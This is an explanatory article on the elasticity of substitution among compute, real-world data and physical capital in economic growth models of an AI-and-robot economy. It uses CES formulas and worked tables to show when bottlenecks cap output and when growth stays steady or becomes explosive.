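# Elasticity of Substitution among Data, Compute and Physical Capital in Growth Models with Robots

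## Inputs, substitution and the CES formula

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. The economist John Hicks introduced it in 1932, and for most of its history economists have applied it to workers and machines. Models of an economy run by AI and robots apply it more widely, because such an economy needs chips, data from which AI systems can learn physical tasks, and the robots, factories and power plants that do the physical work. These stocks grow at different speeds. If the fastest-growing one can replace the others, output can keep up with it. Otherwise the slower ones hold output back, and the elasticity determines how much.

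A firm that wants robots to pack mixed groceries into boxes might have unlimited compute, three hundred hours of recordings of robots doing this work, and ten robots. The compute can probably replace some of the recordings, because engineers can train a larger model on the same hours or have virtual robots practise in a simulated warehouse. It can also make up for a few missing robots, since robots with better software drop fewer eggs and waste fewer movements. But an arm can lift only so many items in an hour, so once the software has eliminated wasted movement, adding compute won't increase the number of boxes packed.

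Real firms face a milder form of this shortage. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) separates the digital AI that most people use from "physical AI", which reads sensors and plans what a robot does. Training physical AI to make fewer errors takes enormous amounts of data, and industrial data are expensive to acquire. To ease the shortage, the roadmap proposes combining learned models with engineering models and using generative AI. It also describes digital twins, detailed simulations of a particular machine or plant, as useful for complex systems.

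### The three inputs

Compute (C) means chips and the calculations they perform. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) notes that computing resources are, in economic terms, a form of capital, meaning durable goods that help produce other goods. By that definition, chips and robot arms are both capital. This section gives them separate letters because the dispute is about whether one can replace the other.

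Physical capital (K) covers the remaining equipment: robots, machines, factories, laboratories and power plants. Some of this equipment can make more of itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an economy in which AI and dextrous robots extract materials, make parts, assemble robots and build factories and power plants. They also produce the chips used to train the AI controlling the robots, so K contributes to the growth of C.

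Real-world data (D) are recordings of physical tasks and their results. This definition excludes simulated and generated recordings because compute produces them, so counting them as data would settle by definition whether compute can replace data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) builds a macroeconomic model around three properties of data: they are a by-product of economic activity, they last, and data from one task can raise productivity in another. It also treats AI and data as strong complements. In this model, a packing firm would accumulate data as it packs, so the growth of D would depend on the number of robots at work.

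An embodied growth model combines these pieces in an economy where AI acts through machines that have to be built and that learn from physical experience. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) gives an example in which online AI models control industrial robots, and the robots send training data back to the models. The remaining notation is L for human labour and Y for output.

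### The elasticity and the formula

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one per cent and output stays the same. For compute and physical capital, with p_C and p_K for the cost of renting a unit of each:

σ = d ln(C/K) / d ln(p_K/p_C)

If chips become 10 per cent cheaper relative to robots, a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of chips to robots by about 5 per cent when σ is 0.5 and by about 20 per cent when σ is 2.

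In general σ can differ from one mix of inputs to the next. The CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") assumes that it does not:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is a weight between zero and one, and the substitution parameter ρ is negative when σ is below one and positive when σ is above one. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow popularised the function in 1961, as Nerlove (1967) recounts in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*.

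The CES formula has three special cases. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and output equals the smaller of the two. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models with AI, gives the examples of left and right shoes, and of bicycle frames and wheels, which are needed in a ratio of one to two. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, C^a × K^(1−a), in which one per cent more compute always raises output by a × 1 per cent. When σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes, output is the weighted sum aC + (1 − a)K, and a firm buys only the input that produces the same output at lower cost.

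In the table, both inputs have equal weight, physical capital stays at 1 and compute rises from 1 to 100. The last row shows compute's share of total spending when compute reaches 100, assuming each input earns its marginal product.

| Compute, with K = 1 | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at C = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at C = 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 | 5.5 |
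| Output at C = 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 | 50.5 |
| Highest possible output | 1 | 2 | none | none | none |
| Compute's cost share at C = 100 | 0% | 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

In the σ = 0.5 column, ρ is −1, so the formula averages the reciprocals of the inputs and takes the reciprocal of that average. The reciprocals are 0.01 and 1, their average is 0.505, and output is 1/0.505, or 1.98. Adding compute brings its reciprocal closer to zero, but the robots' reciprocal stays at 1, so output can never pass 2. In the σ = 2 column, the formula averages the square roots of the inputs, 10 and 1, and squares the average of 5.5 to give 30.25. The square root of compute has no upper limit as compute is added, so output has none either.

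Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when σ is above one. With gross complements, a fixed amount of one input limits output however much there is of the other. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call this the case of weak links. They leave out the weights, so their ceiling is the amount of the scarce input itself instead of twice that amount. With gross substitutes, a firm could produce something with no robots, which is a strong assumption for a task like packing groceries.

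The ceiling on output also depends on compute's weight, which equals its share of costs at the starting point where both inputs are 1. When σ is 0.5, unlimited compute raises output by only 11 per cent if that share is 10 per cent, but tenfold if it is 90 per cent.

When σ is just below one, output has a ceiling, but it can be far above the starting level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research organisation, works through the case ρ = −0.2, which means a σ of about 0.83. With equal weights, the ceiling is 32 times the starting output. Below it, output grows much as it does under Cobb-Douglas. A tenfold rise in the plentiful input multiplies output by 2.8 instead of 3.2, and a hundredfold rise multiplies it by 6 instead of 10.

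A single CES formula for the grocery firm's three inputs would give every pair the same elasticity. A nested CES avoids this by first combining compute and data into something like the robots' skill, with one elasticity, and then combining skill with physical capital, with another. Suppose compute replaces data easily (σ = 2) but skill replaces robots poorly (σ = 0.5), again with equal weights. A hundredfold rise in compute then multiplies skill by 30.25, but output rises only from 1 to 1.94 because the extra skill adds little without more robots.

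### Cost shares and Baumol's cost disease

The elasticity also determines how an input's share of spending changes as the input becomes more plentiful. Trammell and Korinek state the definition in reverse, so that when the relative supply of an input rises by one per cent, its relative price falls by 1/σ per cent. At σ = 0.5 the price falls by two per cent, which more than cancels the extra quantity, so the input's share of spending falls. At σ = 2 the price falls by only half a per cent and the share rises. Their example of a falling share is food, which took more of people's incomes when it was scarce. Factory goods replaced handmade ones and took a rising share of spending as they grew plentiful after the Industrial Revolution.

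Computers may be a case of the falling share. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. In slides for the same work, Jones shows that computing's share of US value added has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 per cent since the mid-1980s, and attributes this to rapid price declines that outweigh the spread of computers. The share alone does not identify σ, because new uses for computers raise demand for them at any price.

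Baumol's cost disease is the same arithmetic applied to whole sectors. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol 1967) starts from a half-hour horn quintet, which always takes two and a half hours of labour to perform. The model has a stagnant sector, where output per hour never changes, and a progressive sector, where it grows at a steady rate. Wages rise together in both because workers can move between them. If productivity in the progressive sector grows by two per cent a year, the price of a concert relative to an air conditioner therefore rises by two per cent a year and doubles in about 35 years. If buyers keep the split of their spending constant (σ = 1), concerts shrink towards zero as a share of output. If they insist on the same proportion of concerts to air conditioners (σ = 0), almost all workers end up in the stagnant sector and the growth of the whole economy fades. For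 any σ below one, the stagnant sector takes a rising share of spending. In the robot economy, compute is the obvious candidate for the progressive sector, and robots and recordings would then absorb a growing share of the budget.

### How economists estimate an elasticity

The usual method watches how firms respond to prices. A firm that minimises its costs buys inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same output. Under the CES formula that condition, after taking logarithms, becomes a straight line:

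ln(C/L) = σ ln(p_L/p_C) + constant

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives this version for AI laboratories, which combine compute with researchers. The economist collects the input ratio and the price ratio for many firms or years and fits the line, whose slope is σ. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute and laboratories respond by using 41 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 0.5. If they use four times as much, σ is 2.

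However, prices often change together with other things that affect how much compute laboratories use. Suppose a discovery makes researchers better at using chips. Laboratories then buy more compute per researcher and bid up researchers' pay. Anyone fitting a line to the data would attribute the increase in compute to higher wages, although the discovery caused both. Whitfill and Wu describe this problem and try to isolate wage differences that come from outside the laboratory. They use the local wage for skilled labour, arguing that it affects what a laboratory must pay its staff but does not change how AI research works. This is plausible, though in a city with many AI laboratories, their demand for staff may affect the local wage. They also have only 27 observations, one for each firm and year.

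*The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval 2018) uses far more data, drawn from the US manufacturing censuses of 1987 to 2007, which typically cover more than 180,000 plants each. Raval compares plants in the same industry that face different local wages, and regresses the log of the ratio of capital costs to labour costs on the log of the local wage. Because this version uses spending instead of quantities, the slope is σ − 1. A negative slope means that labour's share of costs rises with the wage, so σ is below one. Local wage differences persist (the correlation between 1990 and 2000 is 0.93), so plants have had time to adjust and the estimate is a long-run elasticity.

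Here too, wages may be high in a place because its workers are more productive, which would bias the estimate of σ upwards. Raval therefore uses differences in wages that have other causes. One is climate and terrain, because people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. Raval leaves out distance to the coast, since a port could help the plant directly. Another is how other industries fare nationally. For example, when an industry outside manufacturing booms, labour markets tighten in the towns that already had much of it, for reasons unrelated to the local factory. Using these differences barely changes the estimates. Formal tests reject the assumption that the climate measures are fully exogenous, but Raval judges the departures small.

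Even a good estimate of σ covers only the range of input ratios that firms have tried. According to Forethought, that ratio often varies only about twofold in the underlying studies, and over that range σ values of 0.83 and 1 give almost the same output. Trammell and Korinek add that the true elasticity may depend on which input is abundant and may change over time. So a model that multiplies compute by a hundred relies on the CES formula well outside the range where anyone has checked it.

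A more basic difficulty with real-world data is that a firm that collects recordings as a by-product and keeps them pays no market price for them, so the regression has no price to use on its right-hand side. Researchers can instead train models with different amounts of compute and data, find which combinations perform equally well, and estimate the elasticity from the trade-off between the two.

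## How the elasticity decides between a ceiling, steady growth and explosive growth

How fast an economy run by AI and robots would grow depends on both σ and whether the scarce input grows. In the simplest case, the scarce input is fixed. If compute is a poor replacement for robots, for example, an economy with a fixed number of robots stalls, but one that spends part of its output on building more robots can keep growing.

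### One input stays fixed

Take the CES formula for compute and physical capital, hold K fixed and let C rise without limit.

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the compute term, aC^ρ, shrinks towards zero as compute grows and only the equipment term, (1 − a)K^ρ, remains. Raising it to the power 1/ρ gives the ceiling on output:

(1 − a)^(1/ρ) × K

If the two inputs have equal weights, and output and both inputs start at 1, this ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The ceiling is 1.59 times the starting level at σ = 0.4, 16 times at σ = 0.8 and 512 times at σ = 0.9.

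The inputs are complements in all of these economies, so that label doesn't reliably indicate how much growth is possible. The economies also approach their ceilings at very different speeds.

| σ | Ceiling (start = 1) | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 1,000 times the compute | Compute needed to reach 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.59 | 3.2 times |
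| 0.5 | 2 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 9 times |
| 0.8 | 16 | 2.69 | 8.31 | about 2 million times |

If compute doubles every year, the economy with σ = 0.4 reaches 90 per cent of its ceiling in under two years, while the economy with σ = 0.8 takes about 21 years. Growth in the second economy slows gradually. The first doubling of compute raises output by 39 per cent, the tenth by 12 per cent and the twentieth by 2 per cent.

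A higher σ always means a higher ceiling. De La Grandville (2007) explains why in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*. The CES formula is a general mean, a family of averages that includes the harmonic (σ = 0.5), geometric (σ = 1) and arithmetic (σ = ∞) means. A general mean of unequal numbers rises with its exponent, so an economy with unequal inputs produces more when σ is higher, much as if its technology had improved. Robert Solow's original growth paper worked through three production functions, with σ at 0, 1 and 2, and each had better long-run prospects than the one before, which de La Grandville attributes to the higher elasticity.

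He and Solow also conjecture from numerical calculations, but have not proved, that output responds most strongly to a change in σ when σ is somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. If they are right, small errors in estimating σ matter most when σ is close to one, which is also where the ceiling appears or disappears.

### Every input grows at its own rate

Robot factories do build more robots each year, so a fixed K is too pessimistic. Suppose instead that compute, data and equipment grow at given rates g_C, g_D and g_K, with the same elasticity between every pair. Differentiating the three-input CES formula gives the growth rate of output as a weighted average:

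g_Y = w_C g_C + w_D g_D + w_K g_K

Each weight is that input's term in the formula divided by the sum of all three terms. For compute, with a_C, a_D and a_K as the fixed weights in the CES formula:

w_C = a_C C^ρ / (a_C C^ρ + a_D D^ρ + a_K K^ρ)

If every input earns its marginal product, these weights are also the cost shares.

The weights on the inputs' growth rates can change over time, depending on σ. When σ is below one, the fastest-growing input's term in the production function shrinks fastest, so nearly all the weight shifts to the slowest-growing input and output grows at the slowest rate in the long run. When σ equals one, the weights stay constant and output grows at the weighted average of the input growth rates. When σ is above one, nearly all the weight shifts to the fastest-growing input, and output grows at the fastest rate in the long run. Acemoglu and Guerrieri (2004), in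 *Capital Deepening and Non-Balanced Economic Growth*, prove the slowest-rate and fastest-rate cases for a two-sector economy.

Suppose compute grows at 100 per cent a year, data at 20 per cent and equipment at 5 per cent, with equal weights at the start. Output initially grows at about 42 per cent a year whatever σ is, because the weights haven't changed yet.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
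|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth at the start | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| After 5 years | 10% | 24% | 42% | 84% |
| After 10 years | 7.7% | 16% | 42% | 98% |
| After 20 years | 5.7% | 10% | 42% | 100% |
| In the long run | 5% | 5% | 42% | 100% |
| Output after 10 years (start = 1) | 4.0 | 13 | 65 | 2,581 |

These rates are continuously compounded, so compute growing at 100 per cent increases 2.72-fold in a year. If all three rates are instead compounded annually, compute doubles each year and growth at σ = 1 is 36 per cent. The long-run rates at the other elasticities are still 5 and 100 per cent.

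The long-run rule can be a poor guide to the next decade or two. Growth falls to 5 per cent in both columns with σ below one, but it takes four times as long to get there at σ = 0.8 as at σ = 0.5, because ρ is −0.25 instead of −1. After 20 years, the economy with σ = 0.8 is still growing at 10 per cent, a rate the other reached after five. With three equally weighted inputs, output tends towards 3 times the equipment stock at σ = 0.5 and 81 times at σ = 0.8. Output still has a ceiling, as in the fixed case, but the ceiling now rises by 5 per cent a year.

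AI might also change the elasticity itself. Trammell and Korinek discuss a proposal by William Nordhaus in which AI makes capital a gross substitute for labour. Suppose saving could expand the capital stock by 8 per cent a year while labour, adjusted for its rising productivity, grows by 2 per cent. With σ below one, output grows at 2 per cent. If σ rises above one and stays there, growth rises to 8 per cent, even though neither input has become easier to produce.

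It is unrealistic to hold growth rates fixed, because people would react to the shortage. In Acemoglu and Guerrieri's model, when σ is below one, the price of the slow sector's product rises more than proportionally, and capital and labour move into that sector. A robot economy would likewise shift spending from chips to robots and data collection, and equipment would probably grow faster than 5 per cent. In their model, this shift narrows the gap between the sectors but doesn't close it, because closing it would remove the price difference that attracts the capital and labour. But their economy has a fixed supply of workers at any moment, so it is more tightly constrained than an economy that can manufacture all of its inputs.

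### Output pays for the inputs

Economists call an input accumulable if an economy can raise its stock by spending output on it or by producing more. Robots and chips are accumulable, but human workers mostly aren't, at least on the time scale of an investment plan.

If capital is the only accumulable input, a σ above one is necessary for it to drive lasting growth in income per person without technical progress, but it isn't always sufficient. Suppose the economy saves a fraction s of its output, labour grows at rate n, and capital has weight a in the CES formula. De La Grandville gives the threshold that σ must pass:

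σ̂ = 1 / [1 + ln a / ln(s/n)]

With a weight of one-third on capital, a saving rate of 20 per cent and labour growing at 1 per cent a year, the threshold is about 1.58. An economy with σ = 1.3 would see income per person level off, because additional capital adds too little output to pay for equipping the new workers. At σ = 2, income per person could grow for ever, though only at about 1.2 per cent a year. (These figures assume units in which capital, labour and output all start at 1.)

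The result changes when every input is accumulable. Suppose the economy spends a fraction s_C of its output on compute and s_K on equipment, one unit of output buys one unit of either, and nothing wears out. Whatever stocks the economy starts with, they approach the ratio in which it buys them. With constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs doubles output, twice the stocks then produce twice the output and pay for twice the purchases. Growth settles at a constant rate:

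g = [a s_C^ρ + (1 − a) s_K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the original CES formula with investment rates in place of the stocks. With equal weights, an economy that spends 10 per cent of output on each input grows at 10 per cent a year at every elasticity, including zero. If it spends 15 per cent on compute and 5 per cent on equipment, it grows at 9.3 per cent when σ is 2, at 7.5 per cent when σ is 0.5 and at 5 per cent when σ is 0. So in this economy a low σ slows growth when investment is uneven, but doesn't stop it. The same calculation can include real-world data if they accumulate in proportion to output and doubling all three inputs only doubles output.

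Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how fast this steady growth could be in an economy with σ = 1 that buys both AI workers and ordinary capital. They assume that a dollar of hardware performs about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year and a human brain about 3 × 10^22, so the hardware for an AI worker costs around $15,000. If the economy saves 20 per cent of its output, it grows at about 30 per cent a year. They call this explosive because they use the word for any growth above 30 per cent. A stricter definition requires the growth rate to keep rising without limit. Under that definition this growth is steady, because its rate is constant.

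The cost per worker covers computing and electricity but not the robot body needed for physical work such as packing groceries. In the model, growth is inversely proportional to the cost of a worker raised to the power 0.7. If a robot body tripled that cost to $45,000, growth would be about 14 per cent, which is several times the rate in today's advanced economies but well below the headline figure.

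Robots are accumulable in this sense only if making them doesn't depend on an input that can't be accumulated. Trammell and Korinek present a simplified version of a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots can replace people perfectly in ordinary production, but making robots requires capital and labour, which are gross complements in both activities. Suppose that, with plentiful machinery, a year of human work in a robot factory yields three robot-years of labour. If only people can work in the factory, all of them eventually move there and their robots supply three times as much labour as the people did, so the ceiling on output triples but output is still bounded.

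If robots also work in the factory, each replacing half a person, a robot-year of work yields one and a half robot-years. That is more than it uses up, so the economy can grow steadily without any more people. If a robot replaced only a quarter of a person, it would yield three-quarters of a robot-year, and the ceiling would remain. Mookherjee and Ray call the requirement that robots more than reproduce themselves the von Neumann singularity condition, after John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines. Despite the name, meeting it produces steady growth. The elasticity is below one in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how well robots build robots.

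### When growth explodes

Constant returns are a natural assumption for robots and chips. A company that wants to pack twice as many groceries can build a second warehouse identical to its first. The assumption is less natural for data, because the second warehouse can use the same recordings as the first. So doubling the equipment and compute is enough to double output, and any additional recordings raise output further. Economists make the same point about ideas, which any number of factories can use at once.

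Suppose, then, that accumulated data raise the productivity of everything else:

Y = D^η × F(C, K)

Here F is the CES formula with constant returns, and η is positive and measures how much data help. The economy would grow steadily without the data term, but more output generates more data, which raise productivity and let the economy buy new inputs faster, so the growth rate keeps rising. This combination of accumulating data and capital produces the explosive growth in *Data-Driven Automation*. The growth rate also keeps rising when σ is below one, as long as the economy keeps adding both compute and equipment.

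Even a small η has this effect, though it can take a long time. Suppose the stocks initially grow by 10 per cent a year and data accumulates in proportion to them. If η is 0.1, doubling the data raises productivity by only 7 per cent. The growth rate of the stocks still reaches 20 per cent after 50 years and 40 per cent after 75, and output becomes infinite after 100. If η is 0.5, output becomes infinite after 20 years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so something that the formula omits must slow growth before then.

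Explosive growth could end because data stops adding to productivity. The data term, a power of D, rises without limit as data accumulates, but a robot that already packs groceries as fast as its motors allow gains nothing from watching more packing. If the benefit of data has a maximum, productivity eventually stops rising and growth becomes steady again, at a higher rate than before. Further improvement would have to come from elsewhere, such as better motors or better algorithms. Whether AI systems could keep supplying better algorithms depends partly on the elasticity between compute and cognitive labour in research, which Whitfill and Wu study.

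Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of explosion, using labels from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. In a Type II explosion, as in the data example, output becomes infinite at a finite date. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. If σ is above one, machines that keep improving can be enough to cause a Type I explosion. The economy's growth rate tends towards the saving rate times the productivity of capital, so if that productivity rises by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate doubles about every 35 years. If σ is below one and labour is the scarce input, the same improvement only makes already plentiful capital more plentiful.

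### Different elasticities for different pairs

So far every pair of inputs has had the same elasticity, an assumption that a nested CES drops. The economist Jakub Growiec and colleagues, whose work Trammell and Korinek summarise, divide all production into "hardware", which performs physical actions, and "software", which processes the information that steers them. In the same spirit, compute and data can form capability, Q, which then combines with equipment:

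Q = [½C^ρ₁ + ½D^ρ₁]^(1/ρ₁)

Y = [½Q^ρ₂ + ½K^ρ₂]^(1/ρ₂)

The inner elasticity sets ρ₁ and the outer one sets ρ₂.

The rule about slowest and fastest rates now applies twice, first to capability and then to output. Compute still grows at 100 per cent a year, data at 20 per cent and equipment at 5 per cent. If the inner σ is 2 and the outer σ is 0.5, capability eventually grows at 100 per cent, the faster of the compute and data rates, and output at 5 per cent, the slower of the capability and equipment rates. Equipment is then the binding input. If the inner σ is 0.5 and the outer σ is 2, capability eventually grows at 20 per cent, the slower of the compute and data rates, and so does output, because capability grows faster than equipment. Data are then the binding input. After ten years, output has risen 6.6-fold when data bind and 3.3-fold when equipment binds.

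The two economies would also benefit from different investments. Suppose both have unlimited compute and one unit each of data and equipment. With an inner σ of 2 and an outer σ of 0.5, output is 2. Ten times as much equipment raises it to 20, but ten times as much data has no effect because capability is already unlimited. With the elasticities reversed, output is 1.46, because unlimited compute can at most double capability when data are scarce. A tenfold increase in data then raises output to 7.5, and the same increase in equipment raises it to 5.2. Equipment helps because an outer σ of 2 lets a firm make up for clumsy robots by using more of them.

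The choice of which inputs to combine first matters as much as the elasticities. The table compares all three possible groupings using the same growth rates and shows in brackets the input that determines long-run growth.

| Combined first | Combined with the result | Inner σ = 2, outer σ = 0.5 | Inner σ = 0.5, outer σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and data | Equipment | 5% (equipment) | 20% (data) |
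| Data and equipment | Compute | 20% (data) | 100% (compute) |
| Compute and equipment | Data | 20% (data) | 20% (data) |

Long-run growth ranges from 5 to 100 per cent depending on how the inputs are grouped, even though their growth rates and the two elasticities stay the same. A modeller therefore needs to justify the grouping as well as the numbers. The grouping in the table's first row is the best justified for physical work, because compute and data are both used to train a robot's software, and the robot then has to act on it.

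Jones and Tonetti mix substitutes and complements differently. In their model, a machine can perfectly replace a worker within a task, but the tasks are gross complements. They point out that a nested CES can also contain both kinds of relationship, whereas a plain CES function of capital and labour allows only one.

Trammell and Korinek show that if the elasticity between a fixed resource, such as land, and all other inputs is below one, output has a ceiling however freely the other inputs replace one another. If the elasticity is exactly one, the fixed resource slows growth but does not necessarily end it. They describe a model by Robin Hanson in which land is fixed, all the relevant elasticities are one, and the cost of effective capital halves every two years. Growth in this model rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year once robots become cheap enough to do human work. In a related model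 by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, land has an elasticity below one, and growth driven by the same kind of robots eventually stops.

Nesting can even reverse the direction of an effect. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) combines workers with AI at an inner elasticity of 2, and then combines the result with physical capital. More AI makes the combined input plentiful relative to physical capital. If physical capital is hard to replace, each additional unit of the combined input is then worth much less, and wages fall. Wages rise only if the outer elasticity, between the combined input and physical capital, exceeds the inner elasticity times physical capital's share of income, or about 0.67. According to the paper, only the upper part of the range of estimates for capital and labour exceeds this threshold, so at lower values more AI would cut wages.

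## The case that compute can stand in for scarce data and equipment

The CES formula gives a low ceiling on output only if σ is well below one and the scarce input stays scarce. Several researchers accept the formula but doubt both conditions. They expect AI systems running on plentiful compute to find ways to produce more from the same machines and recordings, or to do without them. Their argument doesn't require σ to be above one, because with equal weights the ceiling at σ = 0.9 is too high to limit output in the next decade or two.

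Supporters of this case have different shortages in mind. In a note for Forethought on AI research, where compute itself is scarce, Tom Davidson asks whether unlimited cognitive work by AI researchers could make up for a fixed stock of chips for experiments. Applying his answer to robots requires assuming that compute supplies the cognitive work and that robots are the fixed equipment. Matthew Barnett's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation, covers the whole economy, but divides it into work that people can do from home and work that they can't. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss physical production directly, including land, energy and machinery.

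### Estimates near today's mix of inputs

Davidson calls it "heroic" to extrapolate from studies where the input ratio roughly doubles to an economy where AI raises it a thousandfold or more. As far as he knows, economists use the CES formula because it is theoretically convenient, not because data support its shape.

The table shows output when two equally weighted inputs start at 1 and only one increases. The lowest σ is close to an estimate for US manufacturing that critics of Davidson's view have cited.

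| Rise in the plentiful input | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 32 | 266 |

After a doubling, the three economies' output differs by less than 6 per cent, a gap that errors in the data could easily hide. After a thousandfold rise, the most flexible economy produces about 55 times as much as the least flexible.

But the true σ at extreme ratios could be lower than the estimates as easily as higher. In a warehouse, compute might replace robots well while the software is poor, but not at all once the software is perfect. So this argument weakens the evidence for a low ceiling but provides no evidence against one. Davidson and others argue against a low ceiling mainly by appealing to the prospect of new inventions.

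### New methods of production

When an input becomes cheap, firms first use more of it within their existing methods, where it may be a poor substitute for other inputs. Later they invent methods that suit the new prices. If so, σ should be higher over decades than over a year, and a ceiling calculated from short-run estimates is too low. Davidson, who takes this explanation from a 2003 paper by the economist Charles Jones, says that long-run estimates do tend to be higher and that Cobb-Douglas, where σ is one, describes long-run growth well.

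Suppose every method of packing groceries needs compute and robots in fixed proportions, so σ is zero within each method. With today's method, each robot uses one unit of compute and packs one crate a minute. Other methods use n times as much compute per robot and pack √n times as many crates, so a robot with 100 units packs ten crates a minute. A firm that knows only one method gains nothing from extra compute, but if it can switch among all of them, its output is exactly Cobb-Douglas and has no upper limit as compute grows.

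The higher elasticity therefore comes entirely from the list of methods, and it disappears once there are no more methods to switch to. If the best method anyone can devise uses 100 units of compute per robot, output cannot rise above ten crates.

Inventors would at least have good reason to extend the list. In Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links, new ideas raise productivity on every task alike. Coey objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that in practice inventors would have an incentive to improve the bottleneck tasks in particular. The scarce input's rising share of spending supports this objection, because a firm would pay more to relieve a tighter bottleneck, though a large reward doesn't guarantee that a solution exists.

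Davidson adds that AI systems that think quickly could reorganise AI research in days or weeks instead of years. He also describes a limiting case, which he knows is impractical, in which enough AI researchers work through a neural network's calculations in their heads and don't need experimental chips at all. He uses this case to argue that cognitive work can in principle replace compute completely, so σ can't be below one at every ratio of the two. The argument doesn't carry over to a warehouse, because thinking can't replace the physical work of lifting crates. New methods of physical production also tend to need new machinery, which takes longer than a few weeks to build.

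Still, producers have found a substitute for a scarce input before. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* gives the example of the British Industrial Revolution, using work by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. From 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital stock grew quickly. Had the economy kept its old structure, land would have become much scarcer and rents would have risen sharply, but they stayed almost flat. The essay attributes this to steam power, which let Britain use coal in place of farmland and organic sources of energy. An economist estimating σ for land in 1700 would have had little reason to expect that substitution.

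The example supports the claim that long-run substitution can be much easier than short-run substitution. It is weaker support for the idea that compute could replace scarce data and equipment on its own, since Britain had to dig mines and build engines to use the coal. *Explosive growth from substitution* similarly forecasts that AI may speed up AI research dramatically, but that the effect on growth will be gradual because other kinds of capital will take time to accumulate. It also notes that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, so there is little sign yet that the economy is escaping its dependence on workers as it once escaped its dependence on land.

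### More from each machine and each recording

Compute could also raise the ceiling by making the scarce input more productive. Let B be the amount of useful work that one unit of equipment does:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)(BK)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When σ is below one, the ceiling is now (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × BK. Doubling B raises it as much as doubling the number of robots would. If better software keeps raising B, output can keep growing without more robots or a higher σ.

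Davidson makes this argument about AI research. He says that laboratories need experiments, and that the same chips can run twice as many when algorithms become twice as efficient. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that laboratories can't run more of those. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress didn't slow.

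He also objects that economists' estimates cover what happens when a firm gets more workers, but not when its workers become smarter or think faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and in the CES formula, smarter researchers raise the ceiling only if they get more out of each chip. Otherwise they add to the input that is already plentiful.

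Davidson then checks the economists' estimates against their implications. He has been told that they put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. With equal weights, this range implies that unlimited superintelligent researchers using today's chips could speed up AI progress by between 2 and 100 times. After asking AI researchers what they could do with so much help, he finds a limit below 10 implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This argument depends on intuition about the maximum speed, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low one. Even with his higher σ, he gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software progress could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year without more hardware.

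Davidson doesn't extend these conclusions to factories. Researchers can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every layer of their software, but Forethought says that most of these options have no clear equivalent in manufacturing. Optimising every part of a washing-machine factory, for example, would bring much smaller gains. Davidson therefore argues that estimates from manufacturing exaggerate the bottlenecks in AI research. By the same reasoning, those estimates deserve more weight for questions about robots and factories.

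The grocery robots show why B has a limit in physical work. Suppose they stand idle 60 per cent of the time and, when working, move at half the speed their motors allow. Perfect software could keep them working at full speed all the time, which would raise B fivefold. Any further gain would need better motors, more robots or a different way of packing.

There may be much more room for compute to replace data. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a human brain reaches human-level performance with only the data one person takes in, so AI systems shouldn't in principle need more. They expect the first systems that can replace workers to need far more, but they expect the requirement to fall as algorithms improve. A new employee can learn to pack groceries in a morning, but only after many years of handling other objects. This suggests that a few recordings of a particular task can be enough for a learner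 with the right background. Experiments that train models on less data are needed to find out how much compute would provide that background.

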